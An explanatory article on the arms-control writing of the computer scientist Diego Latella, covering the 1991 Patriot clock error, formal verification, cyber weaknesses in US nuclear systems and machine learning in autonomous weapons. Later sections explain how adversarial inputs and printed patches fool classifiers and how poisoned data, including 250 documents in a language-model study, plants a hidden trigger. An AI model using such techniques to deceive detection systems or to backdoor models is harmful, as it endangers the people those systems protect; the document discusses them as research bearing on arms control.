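# Diego Latella on autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command and control

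## Diego Latella, dependable software and the Patriot missile failure of 1991

Diego Latella is an Italian computer scientist who worked on mathematical methods for building reliable software and applied that field's standards to arms control. He has written about software failure in missile defence, cyber attacks on military systems, and autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. He has also written about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, support the decision on nuclear use and transmit orders. His joint work includes the chapter on artificial intelligence, written with the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini and the physicist Gian Piero Siroli, in *Dai droni alle armi autonome* ("From drones to autonomous weapons"), edited by Farruggia (2023).

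Latella made his career at Italy's National Research Council (CNR), in the formal methods laboratory of ISTI, its institute for information science in Pisa. In March 2022 he signed his messages as a senior researcher there. When he forwarded a paper on military AI and nuclear escalation to a mailing list on 13 June 2025, he signed as retired (Latella, 2025). He has kept working on the subject since. The programme for *Proliferazione/non-proliferazione nucleare, oggi* (2026), a conference at the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei, Italy's national academy of sciences, lists a talk by Latella and Tamburrini on cyber and AI weaknesses in command and control.

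For much of this time he also led USPID, the Italian Union of Scientists for Disarmament. USPID, founded in 1982, is a non-profit association of scientists and researchers who see informing people about arms control as part of their social responsibility. It briefs parliament and government. It has also held an international conference at Castiglioncello, on the Tuscan coast, every other year since 1985, according to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Unione degli Scienziati Per Il Disarmo*.

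Latella became USPID's national secretary in 2010 or 2011. The speakers' biographies for USPID's *The Crisis of the Arms Control Regime* (2019) list him in the post "since 2010", but the same document has his predecessor, the physicist Nicola Cufaro Petroni, serving until 2011. Latella still held the office in October 2019. He had left by 27 November 2024, when Forti (2024), a Pisa physicist, was signing letters as national secretary, although the EU consortium's directory still lists Latella in the job.

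He gave the same title on the first slide of *Artificial Intelligence, Vulnerabilities, and Autonomous Weapons*, a lecture at the January 2019 winter course of ISODARCO, an international school on disarmament founded in 1966 by the physicists Edoardo Amaldi and Carlo Schaerf. Latella sits on the school's board. He was once a member of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American group formed in the early 1980s out of worry about computers in nuclear war.

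### Dependability and proof

Most of Latella's arms-control writing rests on the idea of dependability, a system's ability to deliver a service that its users can justifiably trust. He takes the definition from a standard 2004 taxonomy and repeats it in his chapter on military computer security in *Lo stato dell'Intelligenza Artificiale in ambito militare e le prospettive di regolazione* (Battistelli, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2025). The word "justifiably" matters because a system may work every day for years and still give nobody good grounds for trusting it under conditions it has not yet met. Testing supplies some grounds, but each test covers only one run, and any sizeable program has far more possible runs than anyone could try.

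Formal methods give better grounds for trusting a system. They are mathematical techniques for specifying a system and proving that its design or code meets the specification. Latella's *Formal Methods* (2013) is an introduction to them, written for a book on their use in industry. In model checking, one of these techniques, an engineer writes a model of the system and a property it should have, and a program automatically explores every state the model can reach to see whether the property holds.

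For example, a launch interlock might have two keys. Each key is either off or on, and the launcher is either locked or enabled, which makes eight combinations. At the start both keys are off and the launcher is locked. Either officer may turn a key on or off at any moment, and the controller enables the launcher once both keys are on. The launcher must never be enabled unless both keys are on. Engineers write such requirements in a notation called temporal logic, where this one is G(enabled → key1 ∧ key2) and G means "at every point of every run".

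A model checker starts from the initial state and follows every possible move. Within four steps it finds a sequence that violates the property. The first officer turns a key, the second officer does the same, the controller enables the launcher, and then the first officer turns the key back. The launcher is now enabled with one key off, because the designer forgot to write a rule that locks it again. The checker prints this sequence as a counterexample. If the designer adds a rule that locks the launcher in the same step as either key is turned back, the second check finds that the model can reach only five of the eight combinations, four with the launcher locked and one with it enabled and both keys on. The property holds in all five, so it holds for any sequence of moves, however long.

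A careful person could do this on paper with eight combinations. Real systems have many more states, since each extra bit of memory can double the number. Two 24-bit registers have about 280 trillion joint values, and much research in the field looks for ways to cover such spaces without visiting each state individually.

Size aside, the proof covers only the model and the stated property, so the real system can still fail. Perhaps the requirement should have been that two *people* act within a couple of seconds of each other. The property as written allows one person to turn both keys an hour apart, so the specification is wrong even though the proof is sound. The model also assumes that the launcher locks the instant a key is turned back, but a real controller takes some milliseconds, during which the property is false. A worn contact may signal that a key is turned when it is off. A tired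 crew may leave one key permanently on because that is easier.

### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

In 2006 Latella wrote "Il caso dei Patriot nella guerra del Golfo" (the case of the Patriots in the Gulf War), an article for the Italian science magazine *Sapere* about a software failure that had killed people. He was still recommending it in 2025, along with the short article by the mathematician and computer scientist Robert Skeel that explains the error best.

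The Patriot is a mobile American air-defence system. Its designers built it to counter Soviet aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and expected a battery to run for only a few hours in one place before moving. In the Gulf War the US Army used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which fly at about five times the speed of sound, and left the batteries in fixed positions for days. On 25 February 1991 a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an incoming Scud. The missile hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Saǧlam, in a paper reconstructing the failure, reports that it also injured 98 others.

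The official account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) by GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO staff interviewed the Army's software maintainers, then checked the Army's diagnosis against the assembly-language programs and the machine instructions that caused the error.

The fault was in how the Patriot kept time. After the radar first detects something that might be a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it should appear next. It then processes only the radar returns from the range gate, a window around that point. An object inside the window counts as a Scud, but if the window is in the wrong place, the system loses its target.

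The internal clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, which the computer multiplied by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has no exact form, just as one third has none in decimal. Its digits run 0.000110011001100… without end, but the registers were 24 bits long. Skeel calculated in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that keeping the first 23 digits after the point gives 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about 0.000000095. The computed time therefore fell behind by about that many seconds with each tick. Over 100 hours, or 3,600,000 ticks, the error grew to 0.3433 seconds, the figure GAO gives.

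GAO also tabulated how far the window moved as the hours went by:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

According to the Army, the Patriot could not track a Scud once the window had shifted by half its width, which happened after about 20 hours. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours. The clock errors agree with Skeel's arithmetic in every row, but the distances are slightly less consistent. A shift of 687 metres in 0.3433 seconds implies a speed of 2,000 metres a second. GAO gives a Scud's approximate speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres a second, which would make the final shift about 575 metres. Skeel says only that a Scud would travel more than half a kilometre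 in that time. On any of these figures, the missile was far outside the window.

Skeel noticed, however, that the rounding error on its own should have been harmless. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so the clock's absolute reading should not matter. If both times are too small by the same tiny proportion, so is the interval between them. For pulses a second apart, the error is under a microsecond, and a Scud travels less than two millimetres in that time.

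Skeel attributes the timing error to an incomplete fix. The original software was about twenty years old, and programmers had modified it several times to cope with ballistic missiles. One change added a subroutine that converted clock time to seconds more accurately. The program needed this conversion in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert the subroutine in all of them. If ε is 2⁻²⁰ and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the true times of the two pulses, the old program computed (1 − ε)*t*₂ − (1 − ε)*t*₁, in which the errors nearly cancel. The modified program could compute *t*₂ − (1 − ε)*t*₁, which equals the true interval plus ε*t*₁. This extra term grows with the time since the computer was last restarted and reaches the full 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours.

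Skeel attributes this to "further inquiries" but doesn't name a source, and GAO doesn't mention the missed calls to the subroutine. Something like it must be true, though, because a uniform error would have cancelled out.

The people running the Patriot system had several chances to catch the problem. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders declined to do for fear of causing a shutdown. On 11 February the Israeli data reached the Patriot project office in Alabama and showed a 20 percent shift after eight hours. Army officials thought this was unusual because they assumed other users did not run the system for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February but never used the data to work out when the system would stop functioning. On 21 February the office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was.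 Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero. The corrected software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The software error explains why the battery never fired, but a correct clock might not have saved the 28 soldiers, because the battery's missiles might not have stopped the Scud. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical debate over Patriot performance in the Gulf War*, reviewed the Army's two studies and an analysis of news footage by two MIT scientists, and found the Army's scores and the video evidence in absolute contradiction.

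Whether formal methods would have found the error depends on how long the specification required the system to run. Suppose it required the computed interval between two pulses to stay within some small distance of the true one, however long the system had been running. The modified program violates that requirement, and a checker working on an accurate model of the 24-bit arithmetic would produce a run long enough to show this. But an engineer who used the outdated original requirement, a few hours in one place, could have proved the modified program good enough, because after eight hours the window has shifted by 20 percent and tracking fails at 50 percent. Problems with requirements were not unique to the Patriot. Later in 1992, GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* called the definition of requirements a recurring problem for the Defense Department, and also found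 its testers checking systems against inaccurate models.

### The price of rigour

Latella gives an economic explanation for why engineers so seldom work this way. In his chapter for Battistelli and colleagues, he writes that methods exist for minimizing malfunctions and vulnerabilities, and for security by design, which means building protection into a system from the first design stage. Companies often see these methods as too costly, so only a few sectors use them throughout design and development. Elsewhere, manufacturers wait for somebody to find and report a flaw, then ship a correction. Latella points out that the finder may prefer to keep the flaw secret, to use it as a weapon or sell it, and that the correction may introduce new flaws, as happened with the Patriot by Skeel's account.

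The objection has a factual basis. The best-known example of a verified system is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that proving its roughly 8,700 lines of code correct had taken about 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line. The work did prove useful. Latella cites later work by Klein's group in which verified software protected an unmanned helicopter against cyber attacks in flight. But few commercial projects could devote that much labour to verification, and most of it went into writing proofs.

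AI has begun to reduce the work of writing proofs. In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, for which language models had to write both a program and a proof that a checker would accept. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language built for verification. They managed 44 percent in Verus, a tool for the language Rust, and 27 percent in the proof assistant Lean. Models have improved a great deal since, so current success rates are probably higher. Their mistakes also matter less here than usual, because the checker rejects a faulty proof whether a person or a model wrote it.

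For new and fairly small programs, then, Latella's cost objection is weaker than it used to be. It is still stronger for old military software. The benchmark tasks came with specifications already written, but nobody had written one for the Patriot's twenty-year-old assembly code, which had half a dozen time conversions scattered through it. The Cambridge computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, who predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream, expects writing the specification to become the hard part. A model can help draft one, but somebody still has to know how long the battery will run. In February 1991 the officials responsible for the Patriot's software assumed that it would not run for 100 hours, as the battery at Dhahran did.

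## Cyber weaknesses in US military and nuclear systems

Latella's work on cyber security starts from the kind of software defect that caused the Patriot failure at Dhahran. That failure was accidental, but the same kind of flaw may also let an intruder make a program fail on purpose. He wrote about cyber security in "Sicurezza informatica, armi nucleari e stabilità strategica" (cyber security, nuclear weapons and strategic stability), a 2021 article for *IRIAD Review*, the journal of the Rome research institute Archivio Disarmo. Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis. In May 2021 he helped open GI-STS's webinar in Pisa, *Cyber-security, Nuclear Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*.

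He returned to the argument, with newer evidence, in his chapter of a September 2025 report by Battistelli and colleagues, which Archivio Disarmo and USPID produced with a contribution from the Italian foreign ministry. Military systems, he writes, run on digital technology that is as flawed as anyone else's. Cyber weapons are programs that exploit those flaws to get into a system and read, corrupt or block its data. An attacker can also plant malicious code earlier, while a company is making the equipment or a government is buying it. Nuclear forces depend on the same technology, so a cyberattack could lead to the use of nuclear weapons.

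Nearly all his evidence is American. He explains in a footnote that the United States has a rich public literature, that data on other countries is harder to find, and that he sees no reason to think they do better. This is a reasonable working assumption, but he doesn't test it. GAO looks for shortcomings and publishes them, so a country without such an auditor will seem safer than it is. But nuclear states differ in how far their forces rely on networked software, and a less digital arsenal gives an attacker less to attack. Latella took a similar view in December 2021 when he recommended *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, by the Stanford researcher Herbert Lin, to a mailing list. He said the book dealt only with the United States but captured the main links between cyber war and nuclear forces.

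### Tests and audits

The oldest finding comes from a 2013 report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee of experts that advises the Pentagon. It covered military exercises that included the Pentagon's red teams, hackers who attack their own side to test it. Latella writes that the red teams made all the exercises fail, using unsophisticated methods. The Board made the slightly weaker claim that small teams with little time could disrupt the other side so badly that organisers *typically* had to restart the exercise without the intrusion. Red teams probably know American networks better than a foreign attacker would, but these teams had less time and weaker tools than a foreign intelligence service.

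For *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), GAO reviewed reports of tests that the Defense Department had run on its weapons between 2012 and 2017. Testers had found mission-critical vulnerabilities, flaws that could stop a weapon from doing its job, in nearly all the weapons under development. In one test, two people got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Programme officials told GAO that they believed their systems were secure, and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. Latella adds that many weapons connect to outside networks and inherit any flaws in the commercial and open-source software they contain. GAO's finding covers weapons in development, so it gives no failure rate for those already in service.

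GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) comes closest to the warheads. Its subject is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency within the Department of Energy that maintains and modernises them, along with the seven contractors that run its eight sites. GAO took six basic practices from federal guidance:

1. assigning responsibility for cyber risk
2. having a strategy for managing that risk
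3. keeping policies and plans up to date
4. assessing risks across the organisation
5. listing the protections that individual systems can share
6. monitoring continuously

It then scored the agency's documents on a five-step scale from "not implemented" to "fully implemented", in three computing environments.

NNSA did best with its ordinary computers, including those staff use to design weapons, where it had fully implemented four practices and partially implemented the other two. The contractors had fully implemented three. NNSA had fully implemented none of the practices for factory equipment and building controls. For computers inside nuclear weapons or in contact with them, GAO found that NNSA had carried out or begun most of the practices but had no strategy for managing the risk. GAO scored the contractors only on ordinary computers, because NNSA had not yet written the rules they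 were supposed to follow for the other systems. Contractors are also meant to check their subcontractors' cyber security, but three of the seven did not believe that their contracts required it.

These scores measure paperwork, and GAO did not try to break into any systems. An agency can have a complete strategy and a vulnerable weapon, or the reverse. Still, it is hard to see how NNSA could protect its factory systems without knowing what they were. Latella reports that in 2023 the agency was still at an early stage of listing them and thought there might be hundreds of thousands.

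Progress has been slow, though a little faster than Latella's chapter suggests. GAO made nine recommendations and found that NNSA had fully implemented none of them as of May 2023. Latella reports this but does not mention that NNSA wrote the missing strategy for nuclear weapons computing in September 2023. By September 2025, GAO had closed that recommendation and two others. The remaining six all depended on a revised cyber security directive, whose due date NNSA had moved from April 2023 to December 2024.

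### Twelve thousand incidents

The largest numbers in Latella's chapter come from GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022), an audit of how the Defense Department records cyber incidents. The 24 organisations that defend the department's networks logged 12,077 incidents in a central database from 2015 to 2021, including 3,880 in 2015 and 948 in 2021. Latella copies GAO's figures accurately, but some of them have a narrower basis than he implies.

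| Finding | As Latella gives it | Basis in GAO's text |
|---|---|---|
| Malware installed | 11,644 cases, 97.78% of more than 12,000 | 97.78% of 11,908 |
| No discovery date in the report | 91% | 91% of reports, 2015–2021 |
| No method of attack in the report | 68% | 68% of reports, 2015–2021 |
| No evidence that leaders were told | 47% | Estimated 47%, plus or minus 10 points, 2015–2020 |
| Critical incidents without the required report | 29 of 30 | 29 of 30 found at eight of the 24 organisations, July 2017 to December 2020 |

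The malware percentage does not match the counts, since 11,644 out of 12,077 is 96.4 percent. GAO calculated the percentage after excluding 169 incidents whose records it thought unreliable, and Latella repeated it without mentioning the smaller total. (GAO's yearly counts add up to 12,075.) The difference in the percentage hardly affects his argument.

Poor record-keeping affects the incident count more. The Defense Department's manual calls for 46 pieces of information about each incident, but the database requires only 13 of them and has no field for some of the others. Two of the organisations, which together entered 69 percent of the incidents, told GAO that they recorded incidents only after they were over. Defense officials credit better defences for the fall in numbers since 2015. They may be right, but the records are too poor for anyone to tell whether intruders got in less often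 or went unnoticed more often.

GAO's data does not show that hackers have ever got into nuclear weapons, though Latella's description of the incidents as attacks could give that impression. The Defense Department counts anything with an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on a system as an incident, including malware on an office laptop. Intruders gained unrestricted control of a system in only 100 of the cases that GAO categorized. The count also leaves out NNSA, which belongs to a different department. Some of the 12,077 incidents could have involved early warning or nuclear command, which belong to the Defense Department, but the government classifies which parts were hit.

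By March 2026 GAO had closed four of this audit's six recommendations. The two still open concern a department-wide view of incidents and clear procedures for reporting critical ones, which the department had expected to finish by June 2025. One cause of the problems in 2022 was that no organisation was responsible for ensuring that reports were complete. GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025) identified about 500 organisations with a role in these operations, with some potential overlap.

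### Two routes to nuclear use

Latella describes a direct and an indirect route from a cyber attack to the use of nuclear weapons. In the direct route, a state responds to the cyber attack with nuclear weapons. He writes that in its last two Nuclear Posture Reviews, of 2018 and 2022, the United States said it might consider using nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances such as significant non-nuclear strategic attacks. He lists attacks on civilian infrastructure, nuclear forces and their command centres, and the systems that warn of an attack. Because all of these targets depend on computers, he concludes that a cyber attack could provoke a nuclear response. He calls this link direct, "although only potential".

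In 2018 the Trump administration published essentially the list Latella gives and added that it was not exhaustive. The list neither named cyber attacks nor excluded them. In 2022 the Biden administration kept the phrase "extreme circumstances" but replaced the list with a statement that nuclear weapons must also deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". Latella attributes the list to both reviews, but it appears only in the earlier one. A cyber attack that blinded American early-warning systems could still plausibly fall within the narrow range. An attack on a regional power grid probably would not, though the 2018 language on civilian infrastructure could have covered it.

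Wan, Kastelic and Krabill (2021), in *The Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, concluded that other nuclear states have also left it unclear which cyber operations might bring a nuclear response, in some cases deliberately. They expect the red lines to begin with threats to a state's ability to retaliate. Attacks on critical infrastructure are much harder to judge, since each country decides for itself what is critical. Vagueness may deter some attackers, but others may cross a line by mistake because they do not know where it is. For example, an intelligence service might enter a command network only to spy, but defenders who found it there could not easily rule out preparations for war. Wan and colleagues note reports that American officials wanted Presidents Biden and Putin to use their June 2021 summit to put nuclear command and control off limits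 to cyber attack in peacetime.

The indirect route does not require anyone to decide to answer a cyber attack with nuclear weapons. Latella takes it largely from the British scholar Andrew Futter. Latella has also recommended Futter's book *Hacking the Bomb* to fellow computer scientists and urged them to take a more active part in this debate. An attacker can plant a cyber weapon in a system and set it to act later. The victim does not know about it until then, and may never find out who planted it. In a crisis, even the suspicion of such a weapon makes leaders doubt that their defences will work and that their early warning systems are accurate.

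Nuclear deterrence has long depended on each side's confidence that it could survive a first strike and retaliate. Leaders who lose confidence in their warning and communication systems may decide to strike before they lose the ability to do so. They may also refuse to reduce their arsenals, keeping spare weapons in case some fail. Latella thinks both reactions make accidental nuclear use more likely.

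An attack that the victim knows nothing about cannot itself cause doubt. Latella covers this by including attacks that the victim merely suspects, but an attack that nobody suspects is dangerous for a different reason, which Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, two American political scientists, explained in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017). A state usually deters by showing what its weapons can do, but it cannot reveal a secret way into an enemy's command system, because the enemy would close it. In a confrontation, the attacker then stands firm because it thinks it can stop a nuclear reply, and the victim stands firm because it thinks its reply cannot be stopped. At least one of them is more confident than it would be if both had the same information. A cyber attack can therefore make war more likely through doubt or through misplaced confidence, and Latella's chapter deals only with doubt.

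### Old hardware, redundancy and restraint

The age and isolation of US nuclear systems are a strong argument against the idea that a hacker could launch a missile remotely. GAO notes that the weapons now in the US stockpile contain "relatively little digital technology", and American missile crews used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. The argument is weaker against Latella, whose indirect route runs through radars, satellites and communications as well as warheads. Malware can also reach isolated machines. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges and came to light in 2010, infected computers that had no internet connection, probably through removable drives.

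The protection is also temporary. Latella reports that the United States expects new weapons, possibly with more digital parts, to enter the stockpile from 2030. He recommended an article by Lin on cyber risk in the US nuclear enterprise, remarking that some of its points about modernising old systems applied to any digital system. New systems can be more secure if their designers build security in from the start, but they also tend to do more, which takes more code and creates more places for flaws.

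Redundancy is a better defence. The United States detects missiles with both infrared satellites and ground radars, and can send orders over several channels, so an attacker would have to defeat more than one system. How much this helps depends on whether the systems fail independently. If two channels each have a 1 percent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, both fail together one time in 10,000. If half of each channel's risk comes from a shared component, such as a chip from the same supplier, both fail about one time in 200. Latella lists the supply chain among his remaining worries, and shared components are one reason to take that worry seriously.

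Uncertainty might also make leaders more careful. Suppose that in a crisis they see a 1 percent chance that an attack is under way, and that their warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm one time in a thousand. After an alarm, they should think the chance of a real attack is about 91 percent. If they also believe there is a 5 percent chance that an intruder is feeding the system false signals, the same alarm should raise their estimate to only about 17 percent. These numbers are invented, but in general an alarm gives leaders less reason to launch when they suspect tampering more strongly.

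Doubt about communications has the opposite effect, because leaders who fear that their orders will not get through after an attack have less reason to wait, even if they distrust the alarm. Latella treats the two kinds of doubt together, as though both made a first strike more likely. His indirect route is more convincing for attacks on command links than for attacks on sensors, and an attack that cast doubt on both could make a first strike more or less likely. There is no public record of a nuclear crisis in which leaders discovered such an attack, so the evidence comes from theory and war games.

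### AI and the search for flaws

Latella complains about the wait for somebody to find a flaw, and that wait is getting much shorter. In August 2025 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for programs that find and repair flaws without human help. The entrants found 54 of the flaws that organisers had planted in widely used open-source software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that people had overlooked for 27 years in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD.

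GAO's incident data ends in 2021, before these developments, so it provides little evidence of how often intruders could get in today. Weapons that contain commercial and open-source software share the flaws that these models find in it. Defenders can use the same models to search their own code first. The models also make it riskier to keep a flaw secret for use as a weapon, because someone else may soon use one to find it.

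The military often took longer to fix flaws than to find them. One of the weapons programmes that GAO examined in 2018 had fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities reported in an earlier assessment by the time testers returned. After a change to a weapon's software, the weapon needs new tests and then somebody has to install the update, whereas a web browser can update itself overnight. In 1991, during the Gulf War, the corrected Patriot software took ten days to reach Dhahran.

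## Machine learning in autonomous weapons and the campaign for a treaty

The Patriot's software followed rules that people had written. An autonomous weapon that recognises its own targets would probably depend on machine learning, in which a computer sets a program's parameters from data. In *Caratteristiche, prospettive e problematicità dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, their chapter for Farruggia's volume, Latella, Siroli and Tamburrini (2023) argue against letting such systems select and attack people without meaningful human control. Such control means that people understand, direct and answer for each use of force.

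They give technical, ethical and legal reasons for this, and base the technical ones on the state of the art. The latest date in their notes is September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so some of the technical reasons need checking against later work.

### Learning from examples

To a computer, a black-and-white photograph is a list of numbers, one for each pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white. A classifier takes this list and returns a probability for each kind of object it covers. To train one, people label a large set of photographs, and a program adjusts the classifier's parameters, θ, to make the average error as small as possible:

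(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of the n photographs, yᵢ is its label, f is the classifier's answer and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. Engineers then test the classifier on labelled photographs outside the training set, and use it if it does well enough.

The formula covers only the training photographs, so a low average error does not guarantee a low error on a different population. Latella and colleagues mention a British medical school whose algorithm rejected qualified women and minority applicants because it had learned from a biased panel's decisions. They write that good data is especially hard to get on a battlefield because of the fog of war.

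Battlefield data is less scarce than it was. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system, had collected two million hours of drone footage since 2022. But the footage comes from one war, and both armies keep changing their camouflage and tactics. Even a change in the proportion of fighters to civilians can make a classifier much less reliable than it was in testing. Suppose a classifier recognises 99 percent of fighters and mistakes 1 percent of civilians for fighters. If the test set contains equal numbers of each, 99 percent of the people it marks as fighters are fighters. In a town where one person in a hundred is a fighter, only half of the people it marks are fighters.

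Latella and colleagues also point out that different algorithms can give quite different answers to the same problem, and that choosing among them depends on the experts' skill. This is the weakest of their technical points. Human experts disagree too, and engineers can run several models and call a person when the answers differ. That only works when the models make different mistakes, and models trained on the same data often make the same ones. Still, the point fits the chapter's view that machine learning is useful for advising a decision-maker but very risky as the only decision-maker.

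### Opacity

After the Dhahran attack, GAO could trace the error to particular machine instructions. Errors in a trained classifier can't be traced this way because its behaviour comes from the combined effect of a huge number of parameters. Latella and colleagues write that nobody, including the programmers, can in practice understand why a given input produces a given output.

That claim is now too strong. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside a language model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented Texas before it answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. But the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and analyzing a short prompt could take hours.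 Such tools may help investigators after an attack, but they would not help an operator who has a few seconds to decide whether to believe a target label.

### The school bus and the ostrich

In a 2013 experiment that the chapter uses as an example, Christian Szegedy and colleagues made changes to a photograph of a school bus that were too small for people to notice, and a classifier then labelled it an ostrich. A year later, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues gave a simple explanation of why such adversarial inputs work.

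A simple image-recognition model might multiply each pixel value by a weight and add up the results to get a score, Σ wᵢxᵢ. An attacker changes every value by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The effects add up, and the score rises by ε Σ |wᵢ|. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If the weights are all the same size, the attack moves the score about 388 times as far as random noise of the same strength typically would. Real networks are more complicated, but over small changes they behave enough like this for the attack to work.

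Physical objects can also fool machine-learning programs. The chapter cites a 2019 experiment in which a printed patch hid the person holding it from a program that detects people. Latella and colleagues conclude that such errors would be intolerable in a system that selects and destroys targets.

Defences have improved since then but have not solved the problem. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that their best classifier correctly labelled about 94 percent of a standard set of tiny photographs, but only 74 percent when an attacker could alter them slightly. They expected accuracy under attack to level off near 90 percent. People would do about as well, because the attack changes some pictures so much that the original label no longer fits. Perfect accuracy is therefore not a reasonable goal, but the classifier was still about 16 percentage points below human performance.

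Greater skill does not close this gap either. In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues described a program that won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. Human amateurs could easily beat this program, but it had learned to steer KataGo into blunders that no good human player would make.

Armies also fool human soldiers, for example with inflatable tanks, but soldiers differ from one another. A patch that fools one copy of a model will probably fool every weapon that runs the same model. An enemy could develop the patch on a captured drone.

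### Poisoned data

An adversarial input exploits a model without changing it. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns an error the attacker can use later. Latella and colleagues quote a 2017 study by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, who imagined poisoned data that would make a sensor classify a friend as an enemy.

The risk is greatest for systems that keep training while in use, which some officials have wanted. The chapter quotes William Roper, then head of the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, who thought forces should spend the first day or two of a battle gathering data to make their learning systems smarter than the enemy's. Latella and colleagues call this kind of position dangerous. Roper's plan would ease the shortage of battlefield data, but it would also let the enemy supply some of that data.

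Evidence for this premise has grown stronger. In October 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues showed that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models. The same number worked on the largest model as on the smallest, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much data. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and a subtle targeting error might be harder to plant.

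### Knowledge across domains

One of the chapter's premises is out of date. Latella and colleagues wrote that AI could not transfer what it learned in one domain to another, and that neural networks typically forgot old tasks when they learned new ones. General-purpose models now write software, prove theorems and interpret photographs. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) used knowledge from web pages to help a robot follow instructions about objects that were not in its robot training. The chapter's forecast that AI would not surpass people in every field in the near future also looks much less likely to be right than it did in 2022.

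A weapon with broader knowledge should make fewer accidental mistakes, such as taking a farmer's shovel for a rifle. The technical case for a treaty in 2026 therefore depends mainly on mistakes that an enemy causes deliberately. Formal methods offer limited help, because a proof needs a specification and nobody can specify in pixels what a civilian looks like.

### Could machines obey the laws of war better?

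Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in 2010 that autonomous weapons might eventually treat civilians better than soldiers do, because a robot need not shoot first to save itself and feels no anger or fear. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About one in ten said they had mistreated civilians or unnecessarily damaged their property. Arkin has also supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they can treat civilians better than soldiers do.

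Latella and colleagues show that machines make intolerable errors but do not compare them with the errors of soldiers, which leaves a gap in their technical argument. If a machine reliably killed half as many civilians as human soldiers do, even under enemy interference, the technical argument would support using it.

Tamburrini's ethical case would remain. He and Daniele Amoroso, a specialist in international law, set it out in a 2019 paper on meaningful human control for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). They want a person in control partly to stop malfunctions from killing civilians, and that reason does depend on error rates. But they also want someone to answer for an unlawful attack, and a moral agent to make any decision to take a life. A machine with a perfect record would still not be a moral agent. If a machine did err, it would be unfair to blame a commander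 who could not have foreseen the error.

The appeal to moral agency can justify a ban that leads to more deaths. If soldiers would kill 100 civilians in a battle and machines would kill 50, a ban that protects the victims' dignity would result in 50 more deaths, and the people at risk might prefer the machines. Artillery gunners also do not consider each of their victims individually. Tamburrini further replied in a 2016 essay that a fair count of consequences must include effects beyond a single battle. Autonomous weapons could make wars easier to start and set off an arms race, and both could cause more deaths than better aim prevents. This reply does not depend on error rates either, but it does depend on forecasts about how states will behave.

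Amoroso and Tamburrini also asked how much control is enough. They used a scale adapted from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person picks the target and starts the attack.
2. The program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. The program picks a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. The program picks a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. The program picks a target and attacks without human involvement.

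They would make levels 1 and 2 the rule, and allow less control only where countries agree on an exception, such as for shooting down incoming missiles. Even that exception has risks. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot system labelled a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. Its crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

Latella (2020) shared *Focus on Human Control*, a report by the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, in a mailing-list message of the same name.

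### What ICRAC wants

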